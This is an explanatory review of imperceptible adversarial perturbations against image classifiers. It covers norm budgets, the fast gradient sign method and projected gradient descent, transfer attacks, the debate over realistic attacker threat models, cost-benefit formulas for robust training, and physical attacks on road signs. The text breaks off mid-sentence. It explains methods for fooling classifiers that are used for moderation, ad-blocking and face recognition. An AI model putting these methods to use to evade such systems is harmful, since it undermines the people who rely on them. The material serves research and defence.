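# Imperceptible adversarial perturbations as a security threat and as a problem in machine learning

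## What a small adversarial perturbation is, and the two questions it raises

An adversarial perturbation is a change made to a machine-learning model's input to make the model give a wrong answer. The best-known examples involve photographs. A model that correctly names the object in a photograph will often misname it after every pixel is made very slightly lighter or darker in the right pattern, even though a person comparing the two pictures may see no difference. Security researchers study this effect because someone might exploit it. Machine-learning researchers study it because a model that makes these errors has evidently not learned what a person learns from the same pictures, and because they want to train models that don't make them.

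In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the related term "adversarial example" for slightly altered pictures. By 2018 he preferred to use it for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it resembles another input. His example was a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The term "imperceptible perturbation" is narrower and means a change to an existing input that a person comparing the two versions would not notice.

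### The finding of 2013

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture, as a list of numbers x, and returns a label. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so x contains 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. Training relies on a loss L(x, y), a number that is small when the classifier gives high probability to the correct label y and large when it gives low probability. The training procedure computes how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters and nudges the parameters to lower the loss. Someone can also hold the parameters fixed, use the same calculus to compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and nudge the pixels to raise the loss.

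Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network return a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. An exact search is too hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, adjusting the weight until the label flipped. They report that this method worked for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet, then a leading network, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a digital picture.

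Random noise does not have this effect. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, and a network still got about half of them right. Computed changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The result was puzzling because these networks did well on new pictures, and researchers had assumed that a model that could do this would also handle pictures nearly identical to old ones. (Goodfellow notes in his lecture that Biggio and colleagues had published similar gradient-based attacks slightly earlier that year.) The puzzle remains open, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same observation.

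### Measuring the size of a change

Write δ for the change, so that the altered picture is x + δ. "Small" then needs a measure, and three are common:

- The ℓ0 norm counts how many of the numbers have changed.
- The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, however many others have changed along with it.

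A researcher picks a norm and a perturbation budget ε, and allows only perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, give ε = 8/255 as the typical choice in the ℓ∞ norm. This lets each colour value change by up to 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255.

A change of eight steps is not strictly invisible. When Redgrave and Czajka asked people to pick out altered pictures, they almost always missed the smallest changes but noticed the larger ones with some consistency. *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, includes changes at 8/255 and above and explicitly avoids calling them imperceptible. The usual budget is therefore a convention about what counts as small, and a claim that nobody would notice a change needs separate evidence.

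A deeper problem is that a norm does not measure what people notice. Two images can look the same but be far apart in the norm, or look different but be close. If a photograph is shifted one pixel to the left, hardly anyone would see the change, but each pixel takes its neighbour's value, which may differ by most of the range where a dark edge meets a bright background. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two 32-by-32 pictures after slight shifts and rotations. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the largest single change was at least 0.87 out of 1, nearly 28 times the usual limit. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that small rotations and shifts also fool networks.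 Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that a one-pixel shift significantly altered how leading models represented about 40% of test images.

A change can also be small in a norm but obvious to the eye. Sharif and colleagues altered about 4% of the pixels in pictures of digits, a small change by the ℓ0 measure, and people then named the digit correctly only 3% of the time. Goodfellow makes a similar criticism of ℓ2. In his MNIST examples, a 4 and a 9 are 2.83 apart, whereas a 4 covered evenly in noise, still plainly a 4, is 4.8 from its clean original. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the noisy 4 and its original are closer together than the 4 and the 9, because this norm prevents an attacker from concentrating the whole change on the few pixels that turn one digit into another.

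Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for pixel norms. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared people's judgements with pixel norms and several more elaborate measures of similarity, and advises against using any of them to define a small change. It also surveyed 32 papers and found pixel norms in 27, half of which used them because earlier papers had. Still, norms take little computation and are easy to prove things about. A result about a norm budget remains valid for that budget, but it can be applied to human perception only as far as someone has checked that the two agree.

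### Finding the worst change

Within a budget, the attacker's problem is to

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attacker wants one particular wrong answer and lowers the loss for that label instead.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very cheap approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method:

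δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each number in the picture, and the sign of the entry shows whether raising that number would raise or lower the loss. In a single step, the attacker changes every number by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Why should so slight a change do so much? A linear example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and some picture of a cat has a score of 0.5. With ε = 8/255, the attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one. Any one of these moves shifts the score by about 0.0003. But all of them push the same way, and together they come to

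3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

The score falls from 0.5 to about −0.46, and the cat becomes a dog. (Some pixels may already sit at 0 or 1 and have no room to move, which the sum ignores.) Now let him choose the direction of each move by tossing a coin. Most of the moves cancel. The average effect is zero, and the standard deviation is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

To flip the label, the coin tosses would have to land almost 29 standard deviations from their average, which will not happen. The worst change is √3,072 ≈ 55 times as strong as a typical random change of the same ℓ∞ size. As long as all the weights have the same magnitude, this ratio does not depend on what that magnitude is. It grows with the number of pixels, reaching about 388 for a 224 by 224 picture. This is also why random noise is such a poor way to test a classifier.

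Goodfellow and colleagues state the general rule that, for a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, changing each input by at most ε can move the score by up to εmn. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, which is a large budget but leaves such digits easy to read, the error rose to 99%. The gradient-sign step is exactly the worst change for a linear classifier of this kind. It was nearly as effective against a deep network, which misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. They argued that deep networks share the weakness because designers build them to behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train.

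This linear account of deep networks is at best incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along the path from a picture to its altered version and found more departures from linearity in the gradient-sign direction than in a random one, although the linear account predicts none. It still seems right that tiny coordinated changes across many dimensions can add up in a network, as they do in a weighted sum, but the network is not itself a weighted sum over the relevant distance.

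The better attacks depend on the difference. If the loss were exactly linear in the input, one gradient-sign step would already reach the maximum, and there would be nothing to gain from a second. With real networks there is a good deal to gain. Projected gradient descent repeats a smaller step and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the picture back to the nearest point inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Redgrave and Czajka, for instance, use ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may try several starting points.

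In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in many different places, but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the method as the standard benchmark attack. The method can show that a damaging change exists by finding one, but a failed search doesn't prove that there is none, because a better search might find one.

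### What the attacker knows

Both methods need the gradient, and therefore the model's parameters. An attack with full knowledge of the model is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and must either send inputs to the model and observe its answers, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one. Goodfellow warns that authors use "black box" loosely. It matters a great deal whether the attacker sees probabilities or only a label, how many queries he gets, and whether he knows the training data.

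An adversarial example transfers when it also fools a model other than the one it was made for. Szegedy and colleagues noticed this at the outset, though at lower rates than transfer's later reputation suggests. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Changes just large enough to fool the first network on every test digit fooled the second on 5.9% of them, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. Enlarging the changes by a little over half raised the figure to 43%, against 2.7% for noise.

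Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to models learning similar weights when trained for the same task, so that they share harmful directions. If that is right, an attacker can improve his odds by imitating the target more closely. He can train the substitute on the target's outputs, or look for a change that fools several substitutes at once. In a 2016 experiment reproduced in Goodfellow's lecture, Liu and colleagues computed changes against four of five image networks and tested them on the fifth. Its accuracy fell to between 0% and 6%. The changes averaged about 17 brightness steps, roughly ten times the distortion in the ostrich pictures.

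Attackers still do better when they know the network's parameters. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist perturbations of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. It classified 46% of the pictures correctly under the strongest white-box attack they tried, and 64% under black-box and transfer attacks.

### Two separate questions

The security question is whether an attacker can get what they want from a specific system with changes too small to notice, and whether those changes work better for them than other methods. The answer depends on what the attacker gains from the model's error, what access they have, and what they are free to change, which may be far more than any limit on perturbation size allows. A laboratory demonstration that the model errs answers only part of this question. If a cruder method would get the attacker the same result more easily,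 the small perturbation adds nothing to the danger.

The learning question has no attacker in it. It concerns a distribution D of inputs with their correct labels, a class H of models, and a set Δ of allowed perturbations, for example all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255. The robust risk of a model h is

R(h) = E[ max over δ in Δ of 1( h(x + δ) ≠ y ) ],

where E is the average over pairs (x, y) from D, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In words, it is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change produces an error. If Δ contains only the zero change, R(h) is the ordinary error rate; every further change that Δ admits can raise it but never lower it. The learning question is whether a learner with enough examples can find a model in H with low robust risk, and how much this costs in data, computation and accuracy on unaltered inputs. (Mądry and colleagues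 put the loss L in place of the 0-or-1 count, so that a network can train on the worst changes directly; this is adversarial training.) The formula also keeps the label y fixed while the input changes. That is harmless only if no change in Δ alters what the picture really shows, and the digits that people could no longer read are a reminder that a badly chosen Δ breaks the condition.

The answer to either question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. Suppose a website uses a classifier to block a certain banned picture, and the learning problem is solved, so the classifier ignores every change within its budget. An uploader who does not mind visible changes can still get the picture past the classifier by scribbling on the background. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, tested a small version of this case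 on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which at the time nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. When they altered background pixels without trying to be subtle, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked, typically after six tries and with no knowledge of the model. In this case a learner can largely ignore small changes, and small changes give the uploader nothing he could not get by scribbling.

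In a different version of the website, no learner can find a classifier with low robust risk for these pictures, and a human moderator compares each upload with the original and rejects any copy that looks different. The scribble no longer works, and the uploader can get a picture through only by making a change the moderator cannot see.

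## The argument that attackers do not need invisible changes

Few real websites have a moderator who compares uploads with the originals of banned pictures and rejects any copy that looks different, so an attacker uploading an altered copy rarely needs to make the changes invisible. In July 2018, Gilmer, Goodfellow, who had helped to start the subject, and three other researchers at Google Brain and Princeton reported that they had looked for products and services with such a strict check and found no compelling case. Well over fifty recent papers had studied defences against small perturbations, and many gave security as the reason. The researchers concluded that this work had mostly analysed constraints that no real attacker has to follow.

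### What attackers are free to submit

Their argument begins with the attacker's "action space", the set of inputs the attacker may submit. They distinguish five action spaces, listed here from most to least restricted.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An input someone hands him, altered so that a person cannot tell it from the original | An upload to the website with the moderator |
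| Content-preserving perturbation | An input someone hands him, altered in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for a genuine input | A voicemail message that makes a home voice assistant switch off the alarm |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the content or function he needs | Spam, or a piece of malware |
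| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A face, mask or model that unlocks a stolen phone |

Someone pirating a boxing match has to stream that particular match, so his starting point is fixed. A spammer can write his message from scratch and try another wording if one fails.

The people who see the altered input also differ in whether they side with the attacker. Viewers of the pirated match do, and they will put up with the tricks pirates use, such as a cropped picture, a wide border or a film of somebody's television screen. When someone posts an intimate picture to humiliate the person in it, the audience are bystanders, and the picture only has to remain recognisable. A guard at a door works against the attacker, but he normally has no unaltered version of the visitor's face to compare it with. To notice a change, a person needs the original or at least a good memory of it, and hardly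 anyone who stands between an attacker and a machine-learning system has either.

Gilmer and colleagues grant that a subtler attack would be better in many of these cases, but they see subtlety as a preference rather than a requirement. An attacker who can't make an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different input, and may still get what he wanted. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, go further and claim that small and large changes have the same impact on security, because the classifier cannot tell them apart. This is true of a classifier working alone, but not if someone looks at the input afterwards.

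### Five stock examples

Papers on perturbation defences mentioned real attacks, usually in a sentence or two. Gilmer and colleagues took five popular examples and asked whether someone who wanted the result would use an imperceptible perturbation to get it.

Someone who wants a self-driving car to run a stop sign can knock the sign over, put a bag on it, or cover it with a picture of another sign. This works at any angle and in any light, and it takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind knocks signs over too, so the car's makers have to deal with missing signs in any case. (The doctored signs that researchers had tested by then were themselves far from subtle.)

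Malware authors control the whole file, so they seem unlikely to pick a malicious program at random and then change only a few of the features that the detector measures. Capable authors already encrypt the harmful part of the program and randomise the code that decrypts it.

In the other three examples, people can check what the camera or scanner reads. An impostor at a guarded building could wear patterned glasses that make the face-recognition system take him for an employee, but a guard who compares him with the employee's photograph will see that he is someone else. A good prosthetic mask might fool both the system and the guard. A driver could alter his licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, and he has a reason to keep it looking normal, since the police may stop him for something else. But staff can review the photographs, and anyone who receives a ticket by mistake can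 contest it, so the misreading only leads to a person reading the plate. Mud, a retractable cover or a spray that overexposes the photograph prevents both the camera and the reviewer from reading it. A forger could alter a cheque so that the bank's machine reads a larger sum, but the bank will reverse the payment as soon as a teller looks at the picture.

In these three cases the attacker doesn't need an invisible change, and using one would hurt the attack. People would still read the face, the plate and the sum correctly, and their reading overrules the machine's.

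The paper describes its scenarios as sketches, and it neither estimates the cost of the alternatives nor draws on interviews with forgers. The stop sign verdict seems the weakest of the five, because people will notice a fallen sign and put it back up.

### Attacks that change nothing, or change a great deal

The easiest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack, is to submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. An attacker who is free to choose the input can then reuse that one for as long as he likes.

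Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, considers a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate. An attacker needs 50 tries on average to find a mistake. Suppose he can submit 10,000 pictures, and the 50th is the first that the classifier gets wrong. If he submits that picture another 9,950 times, the classifier makes 9,951 errors in total, an error rate of 99.51%.

A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures helps an attacker who tries such pictures until the model misclassifies one. If adversarial training raised the error rate on these pictures from 2% to 10%, he would need about 10 tries instead of 50. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed did raise this error rate. Against this attacker, a model with such a defence is less secure than the undefended one, regardless of its robust accuracy.

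People with no training in the subject attack classifiers in roughly this way for fun. "Not Hotdog" was a popular phone app that reported whether a photograph contained a hot dog. On Twitter, users posted examples of things it misclassified, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

But the test-set attack works best when any mistake will do. For an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, Goodfellow suggests dividing the error rate by the number of categories to get a rough chance of success per try. At an error rate of about 2%, the attacker would need about 500 tries with 10 categories and about 50,000 with 1,000. The attack is nearly hopeless against a speech recogniser, whose answer is a whole sentence. It also doesn't help the boxing pirate, who has to stream one particular match.

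An attacker who has to work with a fixed input can still alter it visibly. For example, Gilmer and colleagues fooled the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with altered backgrounds and random lines. For the background attack, they defined the foreground as every pixel within two steps of a bright one (above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1) and let the attack change all other pixels without limit, which left the digit intact. Enlarging the perturbation budget ε would not defend against these attacks, because the altered images were so far from the originals, by every norm, that a budget large enough to include them would also include images of other digits.

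The network had never trained on digits with lines through them. If Mądry's team had included some, the network would probably have learned to read them, just as networks trained on CAPTCHAs learned to read distorted text better than people do. But an attacker could then draw something else that the network had not trained on. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that researchers measure how well networks handle unfamiliar changes by listing families of changes that preserve content, keeping some of them out of training, and testing on those.

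Crude changes also easily beat ordinary classifiers. Engstrom and colleagues found that taking the worst of ten random shifts and rotations cut accuracy by 26% on MNIST, 72% on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a software engineer's blog post, quotes these figures. It advises anyone who runs such a system to worry about internet trolls trying silly things before worrying about a sophisticated adversary, which seems the right order for a public website.

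### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow is the only named author of one subsection of the paper, because he disagreed with his co-authors about what makes a classifier easy to attack. His co-authors thought that a classifier that makes errors over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack, and that designers should assume any loss of test accuracy makes a system less secure.

Goodfellow replied that security depends mostly on whether attackers can find errors easily, repeat them, and transfer them from one model to another, not on the volume of the errors. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which produces one altered version of each picture. The set of all these versions has zero volume, yet most undefended networks fail on them, and anyone with a copy of the network can compute them in one step. A defence might leave more errors in total and still remove the ones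 that are easiest to find.

He also thought that neither of the usual tests resembles real use. Accuracy on an ordinary test set is the right measure if there are no attackers, and robust accuracy if every input comes from one. A designer should estimate how often attacks will occur and weight the two measures accordingly.

The paper reproduces a graph from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow's *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) that does this for three models. Say that a defended model has z less clean accuracy than an undefended one and g more accuracy under attack, and that a share p of all inputs comes from attackers. The defended model makes fewer errors overall when

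pg > (1 − p)z, which is to say when p > z / (z + g).

For their best defended model the threshold was 7.1%, because the model gained about 13 points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy it lost. Another defended model was not the best choice at any value of p. One hostile input in fourteen is a lot for most services, though perhaps not for a spam filter. The threshold also depends on the attack used to measure g, here a ten-step search within an ℓ∞ budget. A stronger search would lower g and raise the threshold.

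A year later Goodfellow argued that his co-authors' remedy, a lower ordinary error rate, would not stop the test-set attack either. An attacker can repeat the first mistake they find, so to hold them to 5% errors over 10,000 inputs, a classifier would have to get about 9,500 right before its first mistake. That requires an error rate near 1 in 10,000, which no classifier can reach on many tasks because the inputs are too ambiguous. Adversarial training does not help, because the repeated input is unaltered. Goodfellow wanted models that keep changing while in use. His simplest example stores every input and does not classify it a second time. He expected attackers to respond by adding a little noise to each copy, in which case small changes would be useful for getting past a duplicate check rather than a human observer.

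He also described a situation in which the success rate of perturbations matters a great deal. If the man with the patterned glasses fails to fool the system at the guarded door, the guard may arrest him, so he gets few tries and takes a serious risk with each. A system that such glasses seldom fool will deter him. But if the system is on sale, his gang can buy a copy, test every member with every pair of glasses at home, and send the one whose glasses work.

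### What robustness is worth

The 7.1% figure treats every error as equally bad. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put a price on each kind. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model and A − z that of a robust one. A share p of inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model fails on attacks only as often as it fails on anything else. Ignoring the cost of training, the two models are equally expensive when

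cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

(The simplification printed next in the paper has cₙ where cₙz belongs, so it is safer to start again from here.) Cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

cₐpA = z[cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp],

and with r = cₐ/cₙ, the number of ordinary errors that one successful attack is worth,

z = rpA / ((1 − p) + rp).

This is the largest loss of accuracy that a company should accept in exchange for robustness. If attacks and ordinary errors cost the same, r is 1 and the formula becomes z = pA. With a model that is 95% accurate and receives 1% attacks, the company should give up at most 0.95 of a percentage point. Most defences reduce accuracy by more than that, and Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models.

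The answer changes quickly with r, which can be large. A borrower whom a bank approved by mistake may still repay, or a court may make him, but a fraudster will have moved the money to a country that won't help recover it. Suppose attacks are ten times rarer than before, at 0.1% of inputs, but each does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors. Then z is 0.095/1.099, or about 8.6 percentage points, so a defence would be worthwhile even if it reduced accuracy by several points.

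Robust training also costs more than ordinary training. If an error of either kind costs c and the extra training cost is D, the robust model recovers this cost over N inputs only when Nc(pA − z) exceeds D. When z is larger than pA, it cannot recover the cost over any number of inputs. Raff and colleagues put the additional computation at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. This looks high for the standard method, since adversarial training with ten attack steps computes about eleven gradients for every one in ordinary training.

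The assumption that does most of the work is that a robust model stops nearly every attack. To drop it, let q be the share of attacks that succeed against the ordinary model and s the share that succeed against the robust one. The robust model now saves cₐp(q − s) per input and costs an extra cₙ(1 − p)z, so the break-even loss is

z = rp(q − s) / (1 − p).

With p still at 0.1% and r at 100, it comes out as follows.

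| The attack | Succeeds against the ordinary model (q) | Succeeds against the robust model (s) | Accuracy worth giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small perturbation, on the assumptions of Raff and colleagues | 100% | 13.6% | 8.6 points |
| Small perturbation, if the robust model holds up as well as the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues | 100% | 54% | 4.6 points |
| Small perturbation by an attacker with partial knowledge (s is a guess) | 33% | 10% | 2.3 points |
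| Scribble that fools both models | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The highest success rate that Raff and colleagues cite for attackers who know only some details of the model is 33%, compared with 100% for those who know everything. This lower rate makes robustness less valuable, because the ordinary model already resists most of these attacks.

The last row puts the argument of Gilmer and colleagues into numbers. If attackers turn to scribbling when perturbations stop working, the company has to use the success rate of the scribble as s, and the money it spent on the robust model is wasted. With the test-set attack, s is larger than q because the robust model makes more ordinary mistakes. This makes z negative, so the company should refuse the robust model even if it is free. The calculation leaves out deterrence because it holds p fixed, although the man at the guarded door would stay at home if he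 expected to fail.

Few companies know their own p. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies have people carefully label a random sample of inputs and compare the labels with the model's answers. The labellers don't have to notice a perturbation, because the comparison shows where the model was wrong. But detecting rare attacks requires a large sample. Finding no successful attacks in 3,000 inputs shows, with 95% confidence, that such attacks make up less than about 0.1% of all inputs. At r = 100, a rate just below that could still justify giving up several percentage points of accuracy.

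### Reasons to worry about small changes anyway

Gilmer and colleagues concede that an attack nobody notices is easier to deny and may remain usable for longer. A road crew will put a fallen stop sign back up, but an altered sign that looks normal to drivers could stay in place for months. How much these advantages matter depends on how quickly someone would detect and undo a more obvious attack.

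A more general reply is that security engineers plan for the worst case. A defence that works only while the attacker is ignorant of it fails once the attacker learns how it works. Researchers therefore usually test against an attacker who knows the whole model, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still treats that case as the hardest and as the focus of rigorous evaluation. Planning for the worst case has proved useful, since by 2018 researchers had used it to show that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

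The rule supports strong assumptions about what the attacker knows, but it gives no reason to assume that he will keep his changes small. A budget restricts him, and a planner who expects the worst should remove restrictions. Goodfellow also points out that robust accuracy takes the worst change to each picture but averages over pictures drawn at random, whereas a real attacker may choose the picture too. The usual test therefore assumes an attacker who has extensive knowledge and makes fairly strong perturbations, but is limited in nearly every other way.

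Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, think the habit of assuming the worst case has also done damage. Reviewers expect a new defence to be almost perfect against an attacker with unlimited access to the model, but they let attack papers assume that access without explaining how anyone would get it. One example is an attack, published in 2023, on software that flags hospital staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, requests extra records to hide the one he is after. He needs to know the inner details of the software, which a hospital's IT department would normally hold, and which records his colleagues have opened. Even a version of the attack that assumes only partial knowledge requires him to know of about 24,700 requests in a week, 30% of the total, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know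 of about 140.

Their remedy is to protect the whole system. An attacker who has to probe a model before attacking it sends many unusual queries, which the operator can watch for. This seems right for a model on a company's own servers, but it doesn't help when the model runs on the attacker's computer, where he can probe it in private.

Some recent work makes more modest claims for the norm budget. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls it a natural starting point for investigating robustness, then discusses its limitations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a threat model and not "a complete theory of perceptual similarity". *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training against visible changes, such as different lighting or weather. These works do not answer the objection that attackers have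 easier options, but they do not need to if the budget is only a starting point for research.

Automation is a stronger reason for concern. Raff and colleagues note that ordinary people looking for flaws by hand caused the best-known embarrassments of deployed models, and they ask how much worse things could get if software did the looking. But software can also draw random lines and crop videos, so automation gives small perturbations an advantage only if an attacker can compute one perturbation and use it everywhere.

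In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) described a setting where an attacker has a use for imperceptible changes, and offered it as a direct answer to Gilmer and colleagues. Some ad-blockers try to recognise advertisements by their appearance, as a person would. A website that wants its advertisements seen can download the ad-blocker and study its classifier. It can't substitute a different advertisement, because the advertiser has paid for this one, and it doesn't want to spoil the page for its readers. The researchers evaded all seven visual classifiers they tried. For two that classify advertisements in separate frames of the page, changes of at most 2/255 per colour value worked every time. Against a detector that examines a picture of the whole page, they computed a single 99% transparent overlay that a publisher could lay over any page, and it also worked every time.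 An advertising network, which controls only its own part of the page, could hide 95% of its advertisements on the BBC's site with one reusable pattern.

This is the best counterexample of the period, but it has weaknesses. The tests used pages from ten news sites, with 30 advertisements in the whole-page pictures. The researchers had to build their own whole-page detector, modeled on a product that Adblock Plus had not yet released. Invisibility also may not be strictly necessary. Readers never see the unaltered advertisement, so they could not notice a slight change of texture, although the advertiser might object.

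Publishers also had an easier method at the time. Many ad-blockers looked for labels such as "Sponsored" in a page's code, so Facebook kept scrambling the code behind the label without changing how it looked. This doesn't work against an ad-blocker that looks only at the displayed page, and a perturbed picture may then be the easiest method left. Raff and colleagues expect a similar shift in other industries, with adversarial attacks eventually becoming the easiest option as companies fix their ordinary security and improve their models. They advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, and advise governments, banks and firms that supply models to others to start work on it now.

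## Road signs and faces: attacks through a camera

In a physical-world attack, the attacker alters an object, such as a road sign or his own face, and someone else's camera photographs it, often from a distance and angle he can't choose. He therefore doesn't control the exact pixel values that the classifier receives, whereas a website hiding its advertisements from an ad-blocker does. In 2017, researchers disagreed in print about whether physical-world attacks were a cause for concern.

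### What a camera does to a small change

A printer cannot reproduce every colour, and sunlight, shade and headlights change how the printed colours look. As a car approaches a sign, the sign takes up more of the camera's image and its outline becomes skewed. The camera adds noise, blurs fine detail and compresses the image.

The linear classifier in the earlier example gave a picture of a cat a score of 0.5. The attacker lowered that score by 0.96 by changing each of the 3,072 values by 8/255, with the right sign for its weight. If a camera replaces every value with the average over a 4-by-4 block of pixels, and positive and negative weights are scattered randomly across the picture, most of the changes within a block cancel out. On average only a sixteenth of the effect remains, so the score drops by 0.06 and the classifier still labels the picture a cat.

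An attacker who expects the blur can move all the values in a block together, in whichever direction suits most of the block's weights. The blur leaves this pattern intact, but every weight that points the other way now works against him. To bring the score down to zero he needs changes of about 21 brightness steps, where about 4 would have been enough without the camera. (This assumes that the blur does not affect the score of the unaltered picture.)

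Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how well an attack works through a real camera. They altered photographs to fool Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, printed them on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight in front. Software then straightened and cropped the pictures using markers in the corners of each page. The table gives the share that the network still classified correctly, with about 100 randomly chosen pictures in each row.

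| Attack and budget | Altered file | Photograph of the altered print | Photograph of the unaltered print |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step, 16/255 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| One gradient-sign step, 8/255 | 30.4% | 49.0% | 70.6% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label, 16/255 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label, 8/255 | 0.0% | 69.6% | 76.5% |

The multi-step attack was almost perfect on a computer, but when its images were printed and photographed with a phone, it caused few more errors than printing and photographing did by themselves. The cruder one-step attack survived this process much better. Kurakin and colleagues attributed the difference to the finer patterns that repeated steps find. In separate tests without a printer, changes of brightness and contrast undid few of the attacks, whereas blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo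 80% to 90% of the multi-step ones.

An attacker who can choose the picture succeeds more often. When the researchers used only pictures on which the one-step attack had already worked with high confidence, the network classified 5% of the photographs correctly at a budget of 16/255.

### The dispute over stop signs

Photographing a printed page with a phone is a much easier test for an attack than filming a sign from a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs and photographed them from half a metre and from a metre and a half. They allowed changes of about 51 brightness steps to give the attacks a better chance of working. They mainly targeted YOLO, a detector, which is a model that finds objects in a scene as well as naming them. YOLO found signs altered by a multi-step attack 45% as often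 as unaltered prints at half a metre, and 96% as often at a metre and a half.

They also attached prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise did about as well on altered prints as on unaltered ones. They argued that a car that took a majority vote over its frames would recognise the sign.

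The evidence was weaker than the title. At 1.5 metres the detector found only 28% of the unaltered prints, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. The attacks also did not account for distance. One of them, computed against a classifier, happened to produce a coarser pattern and worked better from farther away. Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether anyone could build an object that fools a model under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought there was a good chance that adversarial examples would turn out to be a curiosity.

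Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built two. Their method, expectation over transformation, makes the camera part of the calculation. Let x be the colouring of an object's surface, w the wrong label the attacker wants, and v a view of the object, drawn at random from a range of angles, distances and lighting conditions. The attacker looks for a new colouring x′ that will

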